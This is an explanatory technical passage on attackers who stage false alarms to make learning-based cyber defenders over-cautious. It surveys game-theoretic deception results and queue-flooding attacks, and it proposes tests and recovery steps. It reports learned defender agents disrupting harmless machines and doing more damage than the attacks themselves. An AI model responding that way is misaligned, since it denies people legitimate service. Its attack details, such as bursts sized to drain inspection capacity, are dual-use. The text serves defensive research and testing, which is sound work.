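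If the defender can't list the possible attackers, Gan, Guo and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb. The defender keeps the coverage it has learned, but randomly chooses which of the equally attractive targets to steer the attacker towards, favouring those where an attack would harm the defender less. A truthful attacker doesn't mind, because all these targets offer the same payoff, but a lying attacker usually wants one in particular. In the two-target example, however, this rule isn't enough to deter lying. Under even coverage, the defender would steer half of the attacks to each target, so lying would still give the attacker an average payoff of 1, compared with 0.75 for honesty.

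Gan and colleagues tested both approaches on randomly generated games, typically with 50 targets, 10 guards and 100 kinds of attacker. When all the attackers' payoffs were random, the defender lost very little by ignoring deception. When the researchers added a zero-sum attacker to the list, the defender lost a lot, because the other attackers could now gain by imitating that one. The best policy sometimes recovered almost all of that loss, and the rule of thumb usually did better than ignoring deception but worse than the best policy. A defender therefore has most to gain from a policy that accounts for deception when it would readily believe that its opponent wants only to do damage, which is a natural belief for a security team.

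These results depend on the attacker continuing to act as if it values both targets equally. With coverage of 0.5 on A and 0.49 on B, an attacker who stops pretending and attacks A gets 1.5. The defender could treat an attack on A as a sign of deception, but an honest attacker who values both equally might also choose A by mistake, because B is better by only 0.01. A larger cut in B's coverage would make the sign clearer but would also increase the defender's loss when the attacker is honest.

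The defender in the saboteur example could also protect itself with a policy of leaving one alarm in a hundred unanswered, chosen at random, even after concluding that it faces a determined intruder. A real intruder would go on breaking in for the chance of success. The saboteur would have to do the same to stay convincing, losing 2 for an average gain of 0.99, and would do better to give up. Against a real intruder, the policy raises the defender's average loss per alarm from 1 to 1.19. The policy works only if the defender can find out afterwards whether there was a break-in, which a good staging is designed to prevent.

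### Making the pretence expensive

A defender can also discourage deception by learning slowly. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, studied an attacker who counts the cost of each lie and values later gains less than present ones. A payoff one round later is worth γ times as much as the same payoff now, where γ is less than 1. If no payoff exceeds 1 and the defender waits *D* rounds before using an observation, everything the attacker could gain by influencing it is worth at most

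$$\frac{\gamma^{D}}{1-\gamma}.$$

A rational attacker won't give up more than that to mislead the defender.

In the two-target example, a lie lowered the attacker's payoff by 0.6 once and raised it by 0.75 in each later attack. Suppose this single lie was enough to fool the defender permanently. With γ = 0.9, a delay of 24 rounds would make the lie not worthwhile. With γ = 0.99, the defender would have to wait 481 rounds, so delay is a poor defence against patient attackers.

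Delay also fails to deter lies that lose the attacker little, so the defender needs a learning method that can tolerate small lies. Haghtalab and colleagues designed one for security games, called Clinch. It keeps a range for how much coverage each target might need and tries a strategy in the middle of the remaining possibilities. If the attacker chooses a target, Clinch raises the lower end of that target's range to about the coverage it just tried, minus a small margin in case the attacker was lying. Combined with delay, this brings the defender's average payoff ever closer to what it could get if it knew the attacker's preferences.

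That is compatible with the maximin theorem because the assumptions differ. Gan, Guo and colleagues ignore what the attacker loses by lying and assume that it enjoys the benefits for a long time, while Haghtalab and colleagues assume that the attacker loses something now by lying and gains only later. Staged alarms may be closer to the first case. If the attacker loses almost nothing by staging an alarm, doing so can be worthwhile even when the benefit comes after a long delay, and a saboteur who wants disruption today gains from the response itself, whatever the defender learns. The measures described earlier, such as charging for refused requests, limiting each source's influence and requiring independent evidence, would make delay more effective because the attacker would lose more by each lie.

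Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, calculated how the damage depends on the attacker's resources. Their model is about incentives such as taxes or insurance contracts, where a leader learns a follower's private preferences from noisy observations of what the follower does. The follower can distort its behaviour, but only up to a total budget *C* over *T* rounds. Apart from constant factors, the leader's total loss from not knowing the preferences is

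$$\max\{\log T,\ \min\{C, T\}\}.$$

With a fixed budget, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If the budget grows in proportion to time, no learning rule can make the average loss disappear. The argument again relies on imitation. If the leader could tell two kinds of follower apart very accurately, one of them would gain by posing as the other.

The leader can achieve the best possible rate with a simple rule that averages all past observations after correcting for the leader's own influence on them, and it doesn't need to know the follower's budget. With a worse rule, a little manipulation can help the leader. In one example, the leader's estimates averaged 46% of the true value. A small distortion by the follower raised this to 48%, which reduced the leader's loss, but larger distortions increased the loss.

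Other researchers have studied interactions with several moves. In *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (2019), Nguyen, Wang and colleagues worked out both sides' best strategies when they meet a fixed number of times. They found that a defender that allows for deception can greatly reduce its losses. In *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (2022), Chen, Deng and Li studied games in which the players take turns. If the leader commits to a definite move at each turn, the follower can again bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff. If the leader may choose moves at random, the follower can bring about an outcome only under stricter conditions, but it still gains at least as much from its best lie as before, so randomising does not protect the leader against deception in these games.

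In all this work the defender commits first. If the defender adjusts after every alarm, the order may be reversed, so that the attacker leads with a long-term plan and the defender keeps reacting to it. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) covers this case for learners whose long-run average results are about as good as the best fixed action would have achieved. If the attacker always behaves the same way, such a learner settles on the best response. The paper calls a learning algorithm manipulable if, in some game, the leader can permanently earn more than by openly committing to its best fixed strategy. An attacker facing a manipulable defender may therefore profit from changing tactics over time, for example by staging alarms for a while and then stopping.

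## Testing a defender with staged alarms and restoring it

A tester can reproduce that tactic by staging alarms for a while, then stop and check whether the defender goes back to normal. The test should run on an isolated copy of the network so that needless shutdowns harm nobody.

### The test procedure

Before the test, the tester saves the state of the network and everything the defender has learned, including its thresholds, estimates and exclusions. The tester also sets aside some harmless cases and known attacks as probes. A frozen copy of the defender should judge the probes. If the learning defender saw the probes and received their labels, it could use them to correct its mistakes, and some of the recovery would then be due to the measurement itself.

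The test then has five steps:

1. Run the defender on ordinary activity until its results are stable, and record them as the baseline.
2. Add harmless activity that sets off alarms, such as an unusual backup or a permitted network scan. Try several doses, for example 5, 10, 20 and 40 alarms a day, starting each from the same saved state. Label the alarms the way the organisation's staff normally would.
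3. Keep the real attack the same at every dose, with the same tool, settings and timing. Also run each dose with no real attack.
4. Stop the staged alarms, leave ordinary activity and learning switched on, and keep measuring.
5. Repeat the sequence with a defender that does nothing, and with one that responds but doesn't learn.

Comparing the learning defender with the one that doesn't learn separates lasting changes from immediate responses. The do-nothing defender shows whether responding does more good than harm, and it can reveal a broken test. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) report that their attack tool malfunctioned for several rounds. They thought the defenders were stopping the attack until they tried a defender that did nothing. From then on, they began each day with a round without a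 defender to check that the attack still worked.

They also restored the network from a saved copy before every run, which made the runs comparable. A tester measuring lasting over-caution should restore the network between repeats but not between staging and recovery, because the reset would erase the effect. Hicks and colleagues similarly point out that a defender trained in short simulated episodes can't learn about consequences that come after an episode ends.

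Saved states, a fixed attack and a do-nothing comparison have precedents in published trials. The schedule of doses, the frozen copy and the recovery period are based on engineering judgement.

If people handle some of the alarms, the test should include those people. The tester can check whether they have become desensitised by counting new blanket suppression rules. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) lists such rules among analysts' reactions to a steady stream of low-value alerts.

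If a language model sorts the alarms, the staged activity also has to leave realistic traces in the logs, because a bare list of alerts would not test the model's search for evidence. The benchmark in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) gives each system one alert and lets it search a live log database before it decides whether to escalate.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
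|---|---|
| Harmless activity refused | Share of harmless probes refused, for each kind of activity |
| Response cost | Time each service was unavailable, multiplied by its price, plus staff time |
| Real attacks missed | Share of real attacks that met no response in time |
| Alarms per unit of lasting change | Number of staged alarms, divided by the rise in refusals that remains after a set wait |
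| Time to recover | Time from the last staged alarm until refusals return to near the baseline and stay there |

Suppose 200 staged alarms raise the refusal rate from 1% to 5%, and the rate is still 5% a week after they stop. The attacker then needed 50 alarms per percentage point of lasting change. A higher number means the defender is harder to manipulate.

This ratio can mislead if the defender has a sharp threshold. In the earlier example of a defender that got stuck, four staged incidents changed none of its decisions and the fifth made it block everything. A tester who stopped at four would have found no weakness. When two neighbouring doses have very different effects, the tester should try the doses between them.

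The test also needs enough probes to detect a small rise in refusals. If the true refusal rate rises from 1% to 3%, a set of 100 harmless probes will show about one refusal before and three after, a difference that could easily arise by chance. With 1,000 probes, the difference is about 10 against 30, which is much less likely to be chance. Hicks and colleagues also recommend several training runs with different random starting points, because two defenders trained the same way can behave differently.

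Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, offer a way to follow damage and recovery over time. They divide a simulated attack into intervals and calculate for each one

$$\text{loss} = \sum_i w_i \sum_j n_j\,c_{ij}.$$

Here *nⱼ* is the number of times the attacker disrupted service *j* in the interval, *cᵢⱼ* is how much each such disruption harms goal *i*, such as availability or confidentiality, and *wᵢ* is the importance of that goal. They found that intervals of about a tenth of the run were long enough to reveal the general pattern.

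The totals alone would not have shown that one learned defender suffered heavy losses early in an attack and then recovered, while a simple rule-based defender never regained a service it had lost. Averages also hid the worst attacks. When Cadet and colleagues grouped 100 attacks on the learned defender by how they unfolded, the loss in 16% of them was twice the overall average. A tester should report the slowest recoveries alongside the mean, and count a defender that hasn't recovered by the end of the test as "not recovered" instead of leaving it out.

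Their formula counts only disruption by the attacker. For staged alarms, *nⱼ* should also include every interruption the defender causes, since these interruptions may be the only harm.

### A trial with ordinary false alarms

The trial by Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues is a good model for the middle of this procedure. It used a cyber range, a network of virtual machines built for security exercises. The 37 machines included office computers, a mail server and a payroll server. In each two-hour episode, an automated attack tool started from one machine and tried to take over others. The defender checked for new alerts every 30 seconds and could then shut down a machine, cut it off from other parts of the network, or wait.

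The attack tool had two settings. The "guided" attacker kept to the fastest route to the payroll server, while the "exploratory" one chose its targets more randomly. In some episodes, simulated users sent emails, opened files and logged in to other machines. In runs with no attacker, these users raised the chance of a false alert for each tracked kind of attack activity from 1.7% to 3.3% per time step.

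At every time step, the defender lost points for each machine the attacker controlled and each machine the defender had shut down or cut off. It could not undo either action, so if it shut down an office computer at the start, it lost 5 points per step, or about 1,200 over the two hours.

There were 134 episodes, about 30 for each automated defender. One was a simple rule that acted on every alert. The other two were learned agents, trained in a simulator. The only difference between them was that one had trained with a 1% rate of false and missed alerts. Five people with experience of analysing logs did the same job, always with simulated users present. Against the guided attacker, the average results were:

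| Defender | Score without users | Score with users | Points lost to the attack, with users | Points lost to responses, with users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −2,904 | −2,883 | 2,883 | 0 |
| Simple rule | −4,721 | −9,525 | 1,479 | 8,046 |
| Learned agent | −6,307 | −13,205 | 1,435 | 11,770 |
| Learned agent trained with alert errors | −3,214 | −5,812 | 1,655 | 4,157 |
| People | Not tested | −2,956 | 2,141 | 815 |

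The users' false alerts roughly doubled the plain learned agent's losses. About nine-tenths of the increase came from the agent's own responses, and the rest came from the attack, which did more damage when users were present. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues suggest that the attacker gained time while the agent was dealing with false alerts. An attacker who stages alarms and also wants to break in could exploit this, so a tester should count missed attacks even when the main concern is over-caution.

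Training with alert errors more than halved the losses when users were present, but doing nothing was still better. Whether this makes the agent over-cautious depends on how much weight the attacker's gains are given. With 3.4 times the weight and everything else unchanged, the agent trained with errors would have matched doing nothing. The plain agent would have needed about eight times the weight, and the agent trained with users only 10% more.

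Three of the five people faced the guided attacker, and only one of them beat doing nothing. Doing nothing worked well against the guided attacker because that attacker captured few valuable machines and the scoring penalized shutdowns heavily. The other two people faced the exploratory attacker, which took over many more machines. These two people lost an average of 2,875 points, compared with 8,597 for the agent trained with errors, 10,875 for doing nothing and 14,270 for the plain agent.

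The trial shows that false alerts can make a learned defender do far more damage than the attack itself. It doesn't test staged alarms, because the false alerts came from ordinary work. It also couldn't measure lasting change or recovery, because the agents did not learn during the trial and could not reverse a response. Five people are too few for a reliable comparison with the software, and two levels of false alerts are too few to show whether the harm grows steadily or jumps at some threshold.

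### Why training with random noise may not be enough

In an earlier simulation study, *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations*, Nyberg and Johnson (2023) trained defenders at several rates of false and missed alerts. Performance fell as false alerts became more common, though the learned defenders usually still beat a simple rule. They tested each defender only at the rates it had trained on, which left open how it would cope with different rates. The later cyber-range trial partly tested this, with an agent trained at 1% false alerts facing rates of 1.7% and 3.3%.

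Staged alarms differ from training noise in their pattern as well as their number. Suppose a simulator gives each kind of alert an independent 1% chance of being false at each step. Two particular alerts on the same machine will then both be false in only one step in 10,000. A defender can do well in this simulator by ignoring single alerts and responding whenever that pair appears. An attacker who discovers this can trigger a response with just two staged alarms, as often as they like.

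In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019) compared random errors in a defender's readings with errors chosen by an attacker. Their simulated defender protected a critical server in a network of 100 machines by isolating infected machines or moving the server. The attacker falsified the readings during training, so that some clean machines looked infected and some infected ones looked clean. In preliminary tests, random errors did less harm than errors chosen to make the defender's best action look unattractive.

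The attacker chose its changes by training its own copy of a defender on the part of the network it could see. The changes also worked against a defender that used a different learning algorithm, so keeping the algorithm secret gave little protection. In the strongest version, the attacker captured the server in almost every experiment.

In one set of experiments, the attacker did more harm with one false infection and one hidden infection per step than with two of each, probably because making fewer changes per step let it spread them over more training steps. A tester should therefore vary the timing and placement of staged alarms as well as their number. Because this attacker also hid real infections, the results don't show what false alarms would do alone.

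An attacker can also choose each alarm after seeing how the defender reacted to the last one. This weakens a standard method of protection, which adds random noise to an input and proves that small changes to the input can't alter the decision. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that this proof doesn't carry over directly to a series of decisions, because the attacker can adapt later changes to the noise in earlier steps.

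The obvious remedy, training against deliberately chosen errors, has had mixed results outside network defence. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) found that copying this technique directly from image classifiers was ineffective for many tasks that involve a series of actions. A more specialised method did considerably better. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) found that agents trained against chosen errors coped worse with natural changes than ordinary agents did. A defender trained to resist staged alarms therefore needs to be tested again on ordinary activity, including kinds it has not seen before.

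### Flooding the people who inspect alarms

If a defender blocks activity until someone inspects it, a flood of staged alarms keeps harmless users waiting even when the defender has learned nothing wrong.

Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2018) simulated such a flood in *Two Can Play That Game*, using a model of how a US Army research laboratory inspects alerts. About 1,919 alerts arrived per hour and the regular staff could inspect 1,920, so there was almost no spare capacity. A learned policy could call in staff for up to 28,800 extra inspections over two weeks. The attacker could see the queue and how many extra inspections were left, and chose when to add alerts.

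The attacker failed to overwhelm the system when it had no more extra alerts than the defender had extra inspections. The average wait stayed under three hours in all 500 runs, within the four-hour limit the laboratory considered acceptable. With 10% more alerts, the attacker pushed the wait above four hours in 22% of the hours simulated.

The attacker could also win without a larger budget. The defender had to call in extra staff in blocks of 60 inspections, and its designers had assumed the attacker would send alerts in blocks of 60 too. When Shah and colleagues let the attacker send blocks of 30, it provoked more extra inspections than its alerts required. If every 30 alerts used up a block of 60 inspections, 14,400 alerts would exhaust the defender's reserve. In the experiment, waits became unacceptable in 12% of hours. After the researchers retrained the defender on this attack, it kept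 waits under two hours 95% of the time, and a search for new attacks found none that did serious harm.

A tester should therefore compare the number of staged alarms with the inspection time they use, and check whether small bursts provoke large responses. The study measured only the queue, not whether a long queue leads to wrong labels or a more cautious defender.

When there isn't time to inspect every alert, the defender has to choose which to check first. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) studied this choice against an attacker who knows the defender's policy and can see which alerts are waiting. A fixed order of priority did badly because the attacker could pick attacks whose alerts were rarely inspected. Dividing inspections equally among alert types worked better. A learned policy that varied its choices at random did best, cutting losses by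 about half compared with equal division in the intrusion tests.

A program found this policy by alternately computing the best attack on the current defence and the best defence against the attacks found so far, until neither side improved much. A tester could use the same method to search for harmful patterns of staged alarms.

Tong and colleagues also tested what happens when the defender misjudges the attacker's resources. In the intrusion tests, a wrong estimate in either direction increased losses by only about 5%. In the card fraud tests, overestimating the attacker was worse than slightly underestimating it, but the increase in losses stayed below 10%.

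However, their false alerts followed a known pattern that the attacker could not change. They suggest learning this pattern from past logs of all alerts, reasoning that almost all alerts are false. If those logs included a staged flood, the defender would treat the flood as normal noise.

### Is the caution induced or justified?

When a live defender starts refusing more activity, its owner can test it and a saved earlier version on recent harmless cases, as in the audit after retraining, and also on confirmed attacks. All the cases should come from sources that the suspected attacker could not influence. If the current version refuses more harmless cases than the saved one but catches no more attacks, it has become over-cautious. If both versions refuse more than they used to, legitimate activity has probably changed, or the saved version was already affected.

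Deciding whether to restore a saved version is difficult when the current defender refuses more harmless activity but also catches more attacks. Suppose the saved version refuses 1% of harmless requests and misses 20% of attacks, while the current one refuses 6% and misses 10%. As before, a response counts as a loss of 1 unit and a missed attack as a loss of 20. If 1% of 10,000 requests are attacks, the total loss is 579 units with the saved version and 884 with the current one. If 5% are attacks, it is 2,495 with the saved version and 2,020 with the current one. The current version is better once attacks exceed about 2.6% of requests.

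To choose between them, the owner therefore needs the real attack rate, which has to come from random release.

To find out whether the suspect alarms caused the change, the owner can retrain the saved version on all the data collected since it was saved, except those alarms. If the extra caution disappears, the alarms caused it. This doesn't prove anyone staged them, since a real wave of attacks would have the same effect. To tell the two apart, investigators have to look for evidence of actual break-ins. These comparisons follow from how learning works, but using them to diagnose staged alarms is engineering judgement.

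### Restoring the defender

Once the owner concludes that an attacker has induced the caution, the quickest remedy is to return to a version saved before the first suspect alarm. A version saved just before people noticed the problem may be too recent, because a patient attacker could have started weeks earlier. The owner also has to restore the thresholds and the estimates of attacks and noise, and cancel any account penalties caused by the suspect alarms. Otherwise the restored model may repeat the manipulated model's mistakes. Kloft and Laskov's detector, described earlier, also returned to a safe version as part of its protection against gradual manipulation. The advice on which date to choose and what else to restore is engineering judgement.

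A saved version lacks everything the defender has correctly learned since it was saved. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues had a similar problem when a technical error wiped their entire network. Their saved copies lacked some later additions, which they had to rebuild by hand. An owner who restores an old model should update it with confirmed attacks and new legitimate activity from the intervening period before relying on it.

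This requires relabelling each alarm from the suspect period as an intrusion, a staged alarm or noise, and leaving out any that remain unexplained, as with the defender's estimates. The best experimental support for correcting the record comes from Han and colleagues, who tried to reverse the attacker's changes automatically. For each training example, their method looked for machines whose reported state the attacker might have falsified, then switched those states to whatever made the defender's preferred action look best.

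The method reduced the share of experiments in which the attacker captured the server from almost 100% to below 30% on average. It worked even when the defender misjudged how many readings were false, and it usually did little harm when there was no attack. But it greatly slowed training, and it corrected examples during training, not after an incident. It also uses the defender's own preferences to decide which readings look false. If the defender already prefers to block, the method might change the record to support blocking, so after an incident the owner should run it with the saved version of the defender.

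The owner can then relax the blocks in steps, for example by releasing 5% of the affected activity, then 25%, then all of it. A sensible place to start is activity where a missed attack would do little damage and the owner could quickly restore the block. At each step, the refusal rate should fall without an unacceptable rise in missed attacks. An attacker could stage new alarms to halt the process, so the owner should go back a step only after a confirmed intrusion. The percentages and the rule for going back are engineering judgements.

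During this period, the defender could also be required to investigate before taking any disruptive action. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes a system that works this way. One learned policy looks for threats, a more conservative one challenges its proposals, and the system uses their disagreement to help decide when to ask a person. On recorded network traffic, the system caught 96% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1.8%, compared with 8.4% for the best of three alternatives. Those figures don't measure how well it resists an attacker who stages evidence designed to hold up under investigation.

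The owner should also check that each change has taken effect. On the cyber range, some commands to shut down or isolate machines failed because message queues were full. An early version of the isolation command stopped the isolated machine from sending alerts, so it would have looked quiet whatever happened on it. In another early version, the simulated users switched machines back on after the defender shut them down. Any of these faults could make a recovery look better or worse than it is.

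Finally, the owner should repeat the original test on the restored defender, using the dose of staged alarms that made it too cautious. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) warns that defenders trained against fixed attacker capabilities may do worse as those capabilities change. The repeated test should therefore include both old and new patterns of staged alarms, and both old and new real attacks.
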